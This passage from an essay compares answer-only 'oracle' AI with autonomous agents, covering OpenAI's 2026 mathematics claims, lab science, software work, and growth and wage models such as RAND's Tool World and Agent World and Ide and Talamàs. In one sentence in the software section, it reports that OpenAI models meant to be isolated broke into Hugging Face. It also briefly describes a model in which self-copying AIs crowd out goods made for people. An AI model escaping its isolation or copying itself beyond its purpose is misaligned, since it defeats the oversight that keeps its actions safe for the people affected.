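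The test can also understate the loss. Both scores come from the same model, which its developers may have trained for months on tasks that required tools. The comparison measures how much the tools help during the test, not what the model learned by using them beforehand. An oracle that had never acted during training might score below 50. Exam questions also have answers that somebody could write down in advance, so the test leaves out most of the work in which acting matters.

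Some benchmarks use tasks that can only be done interactively. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, because they can't be worked out before the first move. But an oracle could still play if a person entered each move it recommended and told it what happened. A good score would show that a model can learn from the consequences of moves, which is an important ability, but not that it needs to enter the moves itself. Whether it matters who enters them depends on how many moves there are and how fast they have to be made.

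OpenAI's recent work in mathematics allows a rough comparison between a swarm of agents and a single agent answering one prompt. In September 2026, it announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In October it released results on hundreds of other problems, which came from the same model according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The Navier–Stokes work took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing, whereas nearly all of the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports. A single query to a strong model can evidently achieve a great deal. The comparison doesn't show that Navier–Stokes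 needed a swarm, because the problem, the number of agents and the computing budget all differed.

### Mathematics, where the answer contains its own evidence

A proof is the best case for an oracle, since anyone with enough skill can check it without acting on the world. OpenAI's October release has 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by the commercial product ChatGPT Pro. Most results followed one fixed procedure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions. One is a result on the Riemann zeta function, and people edited its write-up to make it more readable.

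The claim about single prompts comes from OpenAI. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, regards it as unverified until others can run the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If the claim is true, the mathematicians asked a question and received a paper, so from their point of view the system worked as an oracle, even if it ran programs along the way.

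The 372 solved problems are about 9 percent of the 4,000, and OpenAI has not disclosed which ones the model failed to solve. A low success rate does little harm if an oracle's users can easily identify and discard the failures, but it is a serious drawback if they can't. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the systems, which included GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently produced ten proofs, and expert reviewers accepted two.

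A computer can do much of this checking if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. About a third of the solved problems (127 of 372) came with Lean code. OpenAI acknowledges that the other results could contain errors. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that three manuscripts were soon withdrawn, none of which had Lean proofs. Three cases are few, but they are consistent with Lean catching mistakes.

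Lean confirms that the conclusion in the code follows from the assumptions in the code. Someone still has to check that the code means what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The same article reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI has kept all 1,147 pages private while five physicists decide what to do with them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

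Even a correct proof may not give mathematicians the understanding they wanted. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought that the 166-page paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Some of the October papers have the same fault. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that an experienced colleague of its writer said he would, as a journal editor, have thrown one of them straight into the bin. Giving the AI tools would not solve this problem, because an agent's proof can be just as hard to read.

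### Laboratory science, where someone has to run the experiment

Reasoning alone cannot confirm that a drug works. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and the automated search for better programs. In those two fields, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and check each one at almost no cost. In biomedicine, every test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

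An oracle can still save a laboratory most of its tests. Suppose one compound in 1,000 blocks a certain virus, each test takes a month, and the laboratory can run 20 tests at once. If it picks compounds at random, it will need about four years on average to find one that works. If an oracle's ranking raises the success rate to one in 40, the search takes two or three months. But even with a perfect ranking, the laboratory would need a month to test the top compound, which the oracle can't do itself.

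An agent would not be much faster than the oracle. If each batch takes 30 days and the scientists need one more day to read the oracle's advice and set up the equipment, an agent that ran the equipment itself would save one day in 31, or about 3 percent. The saving is small because the experiment takes up most of the time, as Amdahl's law predicts. The proportion saved would be larger if robots could finish a test in minutes.

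The arrangement Zitnik describes is fairly close to this. The AI keeps reviewing hypotheses as results come in, and scientists choose which experiments to pursue. An oracle could fill that role if developers fed it the results as new records. They would have to be more careful about rewarding it for successful experiments, since that would give it an incentive to recommend easy ones.

### Software, where the person is the slow step

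An oracle can write a program, since a program is text, but getting the program to run usually takes many attempts. Suppose a job needs 200 rounds of changing the code, testing it and reading the error messages. Each test takes one minute, and with an oracle, a programmer spends another ten minutes per round relaying the code and results by hand. The job then takes nearly 37 hours, compared with a little over three for an agent that runs its own tests.

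The gap in ability between an oracle and an agent is wider on large jobs. One feat that Genewein and colleagues list is the translation of Bun, a set of tools for programmers with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. To match that pace, someone relaying the code 50 lines at a time would have to handle more than 700 pieces a day, even without correcting any errors. Another item on the list is a system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, confirmed them and drafted repairs. Confirming such a flaw normally requires running the attack on a test machine.

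One compromise lets the AI run code on an isolated computer and hand over only the finished program. People then review the work once instead of 200 times, and the system still affects the outside world only through what it delivers. This recovers most of the lost speed, but 500,000 lines are too many to read closely, and the tests will miss whatever the people who wrote them didn't think of. The arrangement is also only safe if the isolation holds. OpenAI's models were supposed to be cut off from the internet in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face.

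## How much economic growth an answer-only AI could deliver

A programmer who passes code back and forth for an oracle slows down one job, but if people have to carry out an oracle's answers everywhere, they limit the growth of the whole economy. How much growth is lost depends mainly on how much of the work people still have to do.

### The limit set by the work people still do

Suppose an insurance office takes ten hours to settle a claim. Eight hours go on analysis that an oracle could do, and two go on work that people must do themselves, such as visiting the property and making the payment. Call the human share of the work f, here 0.2, and let s be the number of times faster the oracle does the rest. By Amdahl's law, the office can settle claims

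1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

times as fast as before. An oracle that works ten times as fast as the staff speeds up the office 3.6 times, and one that works a hundred times as fast speeds it up 4.8 times. Even instant answers can't get it past 1/f, which is 5.

An agent that could also inspect the property by drone and send the payment might reduce f to 0.05, which raises the limit from 5 to 20. The difference between the oracle and the agent is much smaller when the AI is slow. If the AI is only twice as fast as the staff, the office speeds up 1.7 times with the oracle and 1.9 times with the agent. As AI improves, keeping it from acting therefore sacrifices more of the potential speedup.

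The calculation assumes that the office has enough claims to fill the hours its staff save.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Growth economists apply the same idea to a whole economy. They call the tasks that machines can't speed up "weak links", because a shortage of one holds back total output. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well more of one task makes up for too little of another. If σ is 0, tasks have to come in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frames of bicycles. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited.

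*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit for AI research with unlimited computing power. If people must do a share f of the tasks, research output can rise by at most a factor of

f^(−1/(1 − σ))

This limit is again 1/f when σ is 0, and it rises with σ because abundant machine work partly makes up for scarce human work.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft by two Stanford economists, ask a slightly different question. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while the amount of every other kind of work stays the same. If s now stands for the share of GDP that used to pay for the automated tasks, output rises by a factor of

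(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The σ of 0.3 is based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Only the first formula lets freed workers move to the remaining tasks. The table applies both formulas to a simple economy in which people initially do all the tasks.

| Share of work left to people | Limit if tasks come in fixed proportions | Limit if σ is 0.3 | Limit if σ is 0.3 and freed workers do nothing new |
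|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 20 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 720 | 7.2 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would add at most about 2 percent to GDP if σ is 0.5 or less. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the work that a person could do remotely with a computer, which is roughly the work a perfect oracle could take over. They assume this work is worth a third of GDP. Automating it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 18 percent, which seems very small given how much of the economy would be automated.

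Much of the reason is that this calculation assumes freed workers do nothing new. If the remaining human jobs are worth another third of GDP and the freed workers move into them, the labour available for those jobs doubles. The same formula then gives a gain of nearly 50 percent. This figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that an accountant can work as a nurse or an electrician.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

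*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, provides the most direct comparison of AI that assists people with AI that works by itself. It simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World it can replace workers and researchers and make copies of itself.

Output in Tool World is

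Y = K^α × (A × L_H)^(1 − α)

and in Agent World it is

Y = K^α × [A × (L_H + ω × L_AI)]^(1 − α)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Y is output, or GDP.
- K is physical capital, such as buildings and machines.
- L_H is the number of human workers, which grows slowly with the population.
- A is the level of technology, which multiplies what each worker can do.
- α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to capital, set at 0.35.
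- L_AI is the number of AI workers.
- ω (omega) is the number of human workers that one AI worker is worth, between 1 and 10.

Suppose an economy gains one AI worker, as productive as a person, for every human worker. The labour term doubles, and output immediately rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or 57 percent. Output rises less than labour because the new workers have to share the existing machines and buildings. Once investment has supplied enough additional machines and buildings, output doubles too.

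The number of AI workers depends on computing hardware:

L_AI = χ × K_C

K_C is the stock of hardware, and χ (chi) is the number of full-time AI workers that one unit of it can run. Sytsma lets χ range from 0.00001 to 0.01. An economy with 10 billion units of hardware would have 100,000 AI workers at the low end and 100 million at the high end. The stock grows as the economy invests between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP in hardware, and the price of hardware falls by 15 percent a year.

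After a takeoff date between 2026 and 2030, χ can also rise as hardware gets cheaper. This rise represents agents helping to produce more agents. By 2045, hardware would cost about 4 percent of its 2025 price. Each unit would then run about 26 times as many AI workers as before in the strongest version of this feedback, and about 1.4 times as many in the weakest.

AI also affects the growth of technology. The number of new ideas depends on the amount of research, R, and each further improvement in productivity takes more research than the last. In Tool World,

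R = (1 + ψ_tool) × human researchers

where ψ_tool (psi) is between 0.1 and 0.9, so tools make each researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World,

R = human researchers + ψ_agent × AI researchers

where each AI researcher is worth between 1 and 20 people. With 100,000 human researchers and a tool boost of 50 percent, Tool World has the equivalent of 150,000 researchers. With a million AI researchers worth five people each, Agent World has the equivalent of 5.1 million.

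### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI terms, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

By 2045, the Agent World economy is on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. The gap is much smaller in a typical run. If the two economies grew at their median rates of 4.6 and 2.0 percent for 20 years, Agent World's would end up about 1.65 times as large. The mean is higher because a few runs produce enormous economies. For example, one run in which Agent World's economy was 1,000 times as large would add 1 to the average over 1,000 runs.

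In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World, typically by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to inefficient agents and a shortage of computing power. The equations also contribute, because human researchers get a boost from AI tools only in Tool World. Agent World therefore does less research than Tool World when it has few agents. A real economy with agents would presumably keep using tools too.

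The growth gap depends most on χ, but also heavily on the share of GDP invested in computing and the productivity of AI researchers. Sytsma describes the ranges for χ and AI researchers' productivity as highly speculative, with no direct evidence for them, so the estimated size of the gap rests mostly on guesses.

Growth also rises unevenly with the share of researchers who are AIs. Where AIs make up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World gains little over Tool World. Where they make up at least 90 percent, it grows more than 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045. Sytsma suggests that a country which adopts agents only partly may get only a fraction of the benefit. But in this model a government doesn't choose the share of AI researchers. The share is high in runs where AI workers are cheap to create, and cheap AI workers also raise output directly. A country with expensive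 agents therefore can't infer from this pattern what it would gain by using more of them.

### The price of forgoing agents

Sytsma also estimates how much a country would lose by choosing Tool World until 2045. Sytsma measures the loss as the extra output Tool World would need for a planner to consider the two worlds equally good, with future output discounted by 8 percent a year. A planner who hardly minds risk would need 23 percent more output, worth 2.8 times the country's 2025 GDP. A very risk-averse planner would need 10 percent more, or 1.2 times 2025 GDP. The risk-averse planner needs less because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few runs with exceptionally high output.

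Sytsma calls the threshold, a loss of more than a year's GDP, relatively modest, since preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more. The cost rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the growth gap continues after 2045.

A country might also delay agents instead of forgoing them. Sytsma values each year of earlier takeoff at a median of 60 percent of GDP, or about 5 percent per month, and infers that safety measures that delay takeoff by 24 months would use up the whole 1.2 times GDP. This probably exaggerates the cost of delay, because the method treats all growth in an Agent World economy as postponed, including growth that would have happened without agents. Applied to an economy with no AI that grows by 1.8 percent a year, the same method would put the cost of a year's delay at nearly 20 percent of GDP. About a third of the 60 percent is therefore ordinary growth, which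 delaying agents wouldn't postpone.

### Assumptions that favour agents

Agent World adds AI workers to human workers as if the two were interchangeable. In RAND's equation, an economy with 100 human workers and 900 AI workers, each as productive as a person, has the labour of 1,000 people. But suppose a fifth of the work has to be done by people, and tasks come in fixed proportions. The 100 people can then keep only 400 AI workers busy. The other 500 have nothing to do, and adding more wouldn't raise output. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be significantly lower if agents and people were complements.

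Even agents that can do every task may need people to check their work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification is the last weak link, and that it limits growth even if AI does 99 percent of the work and essential oversight is only the remaining 1 percent. By the simple 1/f rule, the limit is still a hundredfold increase, so the bottleneck could take a long time to matter. The paper also warns that unchecked agents can produce output that only looks valuable. If so, some of the time people spend reviewing an oracle's answers would also be needed with agents.

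RAND's model also assumes that agents are safe, that the economy adapts to them without unemployment or political backlash, and that everything they produce benefits people. In some runs, AI workers outnumber human workers by thousands to one, and the model sets no separate limit on the electricity available to run them. For these reasons, Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefit.

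Agents' output may not benefit people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. If nobody can reliably distinguish machines that copy themselves too quickly from those that work properly, the fast copiers take over. All economic activity then consists of AI making more AI, and people consume nothing.

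### Assumptions that hold tools back

In Tool World, AI tools affect the economy only by speeding up research. A clerk who handles twice as many files with an AI assistant adds nothing to GDP there. Yet the evidence behind the 10 to 90 percent range for researchers comes from various occupations, where Sytsma cites productivity gains of 14 to 60 percent. If tools made all workers 20 percent more productive, output would rise by 13 percent immediately and by 20 percent once investment caught up. Both are far above the 3 percent that Tool World gains by 2045.

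The boost to research also stays the same throughout a run. A tool that makes researchers 50 percent more productive in 2025 still makes them 50 percent more productive in 2045, even though AI would presumably have improved by then. By contrast, in the model in *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), human judgment remains indispensable, but improvements in AI raise scientific productivity nonlinearly, and more so when more scientists are expert at using it.

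Fitting RAND's model to the 2025 data may further weaken the boost from tools. Sytsma chooses a constant, λ (lambda), so that productivity grows by 0.9 percent in 2025, a rate that already includes "whatever AI assistance is assumed in 2025". Suppose the assumed boost is 50 percent. If λ is chosen with the tools counted, it has to be a third lower than it would be without them, so the tools only bring growth back to 0.9 percent and Tool World gains nothing. If λ is chosen without the tools, adding them raises initial productivity growth to 1.35 percent, and RAND's equations give a GDP about 8 percent higher by 2045. The reported 3 percent lies between these two cases, and the report doesn't describe the calibration in enough detail to account for it.

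This still leaves a large gap with Agent World, since a gain of 8 percent is small. But it makes the reported 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a poor estimate of what even today's assistive AI could add.

### What a highly capable oracle would change

RAND's Tool World contains narrow AI systems that never reach general intelligence. It therefore differs from Agent World in both how capable the AI is and whether it can act. The model leaves out the case of an oracle that is as capable as the agents but only answers questions.

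If people had to do a fifth of all research work themselves and an oracle did the rest almost instantly, research could go five times as fast, compared with at most 1.9 times in Tool World. If this speedup began in 2025 and a quarter of GDP went to investment, GDP in 2045 would be about 1.7 times its level without AI, according to a rough calculation with RAND's equations. Annual growth would average about 4.5 percent, almost the same as Agent World's median of 4.6 percent.

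A boost that grows steadily to fivefold over the twenty years is more realistic. GDP would then end up about a third higher than without AI, and growth would average about 3.3 percent. The oracle would close about half the gap between Tool World and a typical run of Agent World, not counting any help it gave workers outside research.

The figure of one fifth is only an illustration, and the right figure must vary greatly between fields. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. An oracle would do almost all of the work in pure mathematics, but in drug research it couldn't speed up a laboratory test that takes a month.

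In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that people must still decide which hypothesis to test. A good oracle could reduce that work too, by ranking hypotheses and explaining what each test would show. It could also help engineers design ordinary machines, such as a better harvester or packing line, that take over physical tasks without being AI agents. The human share of the work would then shrink over time, even if AI were only allowed to answer questions.

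Other delays would affect oracles and agents alike. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the think tank EIG, argues that new ideas will still face barriers to implementation. If a regulator takes two years to approve a new drug, it makes little difference to growth whether a scientist or an agent submitted the application.

### How other growth estimates compare

Agrawal and colleagues write that economists are "far from a consensus" on how AI will affect growth. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates for the next decade. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who question some of his empirical choices, estimate 0.7 points. Tool World's extra 0.2 points of GDP growth is near the low end of this range.

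Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that automates more and more tasks, both in making goods and in producing ideas. Faster automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace of the US private business sector since 1950. Growth then rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. (The infinity means only that the equations stop being useful.)

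These numbers are still changing. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, cites growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario, presumably from a later draft. Its writer expects at least 30 percent, because they think automation will happen earlier than the economists assume.

Forecasts of explosive growth usually assume that AI can do nearly everything. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth when AI can effectively substitute for human labour in most or all tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. An economy limited to oracles could rapidly automate analysis and design, but people would still have to carry out any work that ordinary machines could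 not.

Jones and Tonetti simulate a case close to an oracle economy, in which machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which is 0.5 percent a year in the model. But if machines keep improving at their historical pace, the economy's path is indistinguishable from full automation for the next 75 years. An oracle economy would probably leave people with much more than 3 percent of tasks at first, so those tasks would limit growth sooner. If machines instead improved as fast as computers have, full automation would bring explosive growth before 2060, and keeping even 3 percent of tasks for people would prevent it.

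## When an answer-only AI raises or lowers the value of human work

If the tasks that only people can do limit the output of the whole economy, the people who do them might expect to earn more. Calling an oracle a complement to human work expresses this hope, but "complement" can mean three things: that production still needs some human labour, that average wages rise, or that every group of workers gains.

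Suppose a town has ten experienced boiler engineers who earn $40 an hour and twenty helpers who earn $16, which makes the average $24. The town then gets an oracle AI that can diagnose any fault from a photograph. All thirty people can now do any repair, and each earns $30. This raises the average by a quarter, although the engineers' own pay falls by a quarter. If a hundred newcomers then take up the trade, pay might drop to $18. The town would still need people, because the oracle can't do the repairs itself, but they would earn less on average than before it arrived.

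### How many people one expert can help

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare an AI that can only advise people with one that can also do the work alone. They call the two non-autonomous and autonomous AI, and the non-autonomous version is close to an oracle. Their model, which appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*, starts from an economy without AI:

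1. Each person has one unit of working time and a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve alone.
2. A worker spends her time on one job, and each job involves one problem. If she solves it, she produces one unit of output. If she doesn't, she produces nothing.
3. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

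A worker gets stuck with probability 1 − z, so on average she needs h(1 − z) of a solver's time. One solver can therefore help

n = 1/[h(1 − z)]

workers. If a request takes half the solver's time (h = 0.5) and the workers can solve 80 percent of problems alone (z = 0.8), the solver can help ten of them. If they can solve only 60 percent, she can help five.

Suppose the solver can solve 95 percent of problems. Working separately, the ten workers would produce 8 units and the solver 0.95, for a total of 8.95. As a team they produce 9.5, because every problem the solver can handle now gets solved. Ide and Talamàs assume that the solver's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and can't turn it into instructions, so the workers have to keep asking her for help.

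In this economy, AI is computing power that firms can rent. Every AI has the same level of knowledge, and there is more computing power than people could use by working with it.

### Who gains from an adviser and who from an agent

An AI that can only advise produces nothing without a person to advise. Since computing power is plentiful, some of it sits idle and its price falls to zero. A worker who uses the AI therefore keeps everything she produces. If the AI can solve 80 percent of problems, even someone who knows nothing produces and earns 0.8 units.

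An autonomous AI with the same knowledge can produce 0.8 by working alone, so nobody can rent it for less. The person who knows nothing needs half of its time, which costs 0.4 and leaves her with 0.4. Someone who can solve everything can lead ten AI workers. Each of them would produce 0.8 alone and produces 1 with her help, so she earns 10 × 0.2 = 2.

To see the whole range of wages, suppose people's knowledge runs evenly from 0 to 1, with h = 0.5 and the same AI. Solving the model's equations gives these wages, in units of output:

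| Share of problems a person can solve alone | No AI | AI that only advises | AI that can also work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

With the adviser, production still needs people and the average wage rises by about a fifth, but roughly the most knowledgeable fifth of the population lose because many of the workers who used to pay for their help now get it free from the AI. With the autonomous AI, the average wage rises by only about 3 percent, and the most knowledgeable people gain the most. Someone with exactly the AI's knowledge loses a tenth of her pay.

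Output is much higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only advises, because all the computing power is used. If there are three AIs for every person, the economy produces 3.1 units per person with autonomous AI and 0.84 with the adviser. But 2.4 of those 3.1 units go to the owners of the computing power.

Ide and Talamàs prove that the general pattern holds for any spread of knowledge. Total wages are highest, and the least knowledgeable people are best off, when the AI can only advise. The most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI to an adviser. Either kind of AI leaves some people worse off. An adviser that is too weak has no effect because nobody uses it. In the economy above, an adviser would have to solve more than 36 percent of problems to be used.

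A weak autonomous AI does more harm. In one example, it can solve 42.5 percent of problems, and only the most knowledgeable people gain. They stop helping human workers and lead teams of AI workers instead, so the least knowledgeable workers have to rely on less knowledgeable solvers than before.

The workers' gains from an adviser depend heavily on it being free. A free adviser is plausible if many companies sell similar models, but a company with the only good oracle could charge for it. Someone who knows nothing earns 0.36 without the AI and produces 0.80 with it, so the company could charge her up to 0.44 and leave her no better off. Most of the benefit would then go to the oracle's owner, even though the oracle never did a job by itself.

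If the adviser improved until it could solve nearly every problem, nearly everyone would earn close to 1. The average wage would be higher than in any column of the table, but the person at the top would have lost more than a third of her original income, and knowing more than other people would hardly raise anyone's wage.

### The wage when AI can do the same job

The contrast with agents is sharpest when they are perfect substitutes for people, as in RAND's Agent World. If one AI worker does the work of ω people, its marginal product is always ω times a person's. If competing firms pay for both according to what they add, and an AI worker rents for r, the human wage is

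w = r/ω

Suppose an AI worker rents for $12 an hour and does the work of four people. The human wage is then $3 an hour, because a firm that paid $4 could save money by renting more AI. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a person with the AI's knowledge can do the same work, so ω is 1 and she earns the AI's rental price of 0.8.

That price stays high only because Ide and Talamàs assume a fixed amount of computing power and plenty of profitable work for it. If firms can build more, competition should lower the rent. At a rent of $2 an hour, the human wage in the example would be 50 cents. Ide and Talamàs also consider a case where AI workers outnumber the available jobs. In that case, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve.

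An oracle's price does not limit wages the way an agent's does, because a firm can't rent an oracle instead of hiring a person. Cheaper advice leaves more of the output for the person who acts on it. Competition from other people with access to the same advice can still lower that person's wage.

### When the AI is strong in one field and weak in another

People and AI often work together because they know different things, which a single scale of knowledge does not capture. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) therefore assumes that every problem needs two kinds of knowledge, and that the AI is better than people at one and worse at the other.

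Suppose a farm vet must understand both the drugs and the herd to solve a case. She can handle the drug questions in 20 percent of cases and the herd questions in 60 percent. If the two kinds of difficulty are independent, she can solve 12 percent of cases alone. The AI can handle the drug questions in 90 percent of cases but the herd questions in only 20 percent, so it can solve 18 percent alone.

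How many cases the vet and the AI can solve together depends on what information they can exchange. If they can exchange only finished answers, they solve a case whenever either could have solved it alone. One can solve 12 percent of cases, the other can solve 18 percent, and both can solve 4 percent, so together they solve 12 + 18 − 4 = 26 percent. If the AI can supply the right drug in 90 percent of cases and the vet can adapt the treatment to the herd in 60 percent of those, they solve 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent.

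When people and AI work together, progress in the AI's strong field raises wages or leaves them unchanged. If the two can combine partial answers, progress in the AI's weak field always lowers wages, because the AI takes over cases that needed the person's contribution. If they can only exchange finished answers, progress in the weak field can raise wages, provided the AI is far enough ahead in its strong field, because the AI then stops asking the person about many cases they couldn't have solved anyway.

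This model describes agents because its machines can work alone. But the same equations can describe an oracle if the AI may only advise and its price is zero, as in the earlier model. The table shows the vet's wage as the AI learns more about herds, assuming each request for help takes half a unit of time.

| Share of cases for which the AI knows enough about the herd | Agent, finished answers only | Agent, partial answers combined | Oracle, finished answers only | Oracle, partial answers combined |
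|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The vet earns the highest wage in the table, 0.88, by supervising agents while the AI knows little about herds. She can supervise 2.4 agents at once and raise each one's success rate from 18 to 54 percent, whereas with an oracle she is limited to the cases she handles herself. But her wage with agents stays high only while they lack much of the knowledge she supplies. By the time the AI knows enough about the herd for half of all cases, her wage has fallen to 0.34 with agents but is still 0.54 with an oracle.

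On these assumptions, a better oracle never lowers wages, but the assumptions favour that result. Everyone in this model has the same knowledge, so no expert can lose out to a newcomer. As in the earlier model, the price of output never falls, however much people produce.

### How cheaper answers can cut jobs

Outside such models, producing more of something usually lowers its price, and the effect on jobs depends on how strongly buyers respond. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant and the price halves, buyers want 2^ε times as much.

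Suppose an oracle doubles what each worker can produce and the price halves. Employment then changes by a factor of

2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

For a group of 1,000 tax preparers, ε might be 0.5, because most customers need one return a year however cheap it is. If each preparer can complete twice as many returns, the firms sell 41 percent more returns but need only 707 preparers. Employment falls by 29 percent, even though every return still has a human preparer.

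Most potential customers of garden designers would like a designed garden but can't afford one. If ε is 1.5, sales rise to 2.8 times their old level and employment rises by 41 percent, from 1,000 designers to 1,414. If ε is exactly 1, employment doesn't change.

Doubling the designers' output halves the price only if labour is the only cost. If plants and stone make up half the cost of a garden, the price falls by only a quarter. Even with an ε of 1.5, sales then rise by only 54 percent, and employment falls by 23 percent. An oracle is therefore more likely to create jobs where wages make up most of the price.

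More jobs can also come with lower pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, give the example of ride-hailing apps, which removed the need to know a city's streets. The number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States rose by around 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to everyone else's. The apps probably caused both changes. A navigation app is a simple sort of oracle, since it gives directions and leaves the driving to a person.

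### Judgement about what to do

So far, the value of human work has depended on people having something to add. Economists who expect AI to complement people often say that people will add judgement. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides mental work into three parts. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out a step, such as a drawing or a calculation. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice what is worth improving. Payoff judgement is knowing what to do with a result.

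Better tools replace implementation skill and make opportunity judgement, the ability to spot possible improvements, more valuable. Suppose two product designers each keep improving a design until they can't think of another improvement. The first has an 80 percent chance of finding one each time, so she makes four improvements on average. The second has a 50 percent chance, so she makes one on average. A tool that raises the net value of each improvement from $100 to $150 is therefore worth an average of $200 to the first designer and $50 to the second.

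Payoff judgement is a less reliable complement. A better diagnosis is worth more to a doctor who knows which treatment to choose, and nothing to a doctor who can't choose one. But a tool can also reduce people's effort so much that they succeed less often, and then those with good payoff judgement gain less from it than others do.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that wage differences may first shrink and then grow as tools improve. Early on, a tool mostly helps people with weak implementation skills. Later, most of the remaining differences between workers are in judgement, and a better tool magnifies them. In Ide and Talamàs's model, by contrast, a nearly perfect adviser leaves everyone earning about the same.

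The two predictions differ because the models leave different work to people. Agrawal and colleagues mostly treat judgement as something the worker brings, although they note that generative AI provides some of it too. A good oracle could provide a great deal of judgement if the designer asked which change would please customers most, or the doctor asked which treatment gives the patient the best chance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly criticises models in which judgement stays human, although its criticism concerns agents that learn to plan and decide.

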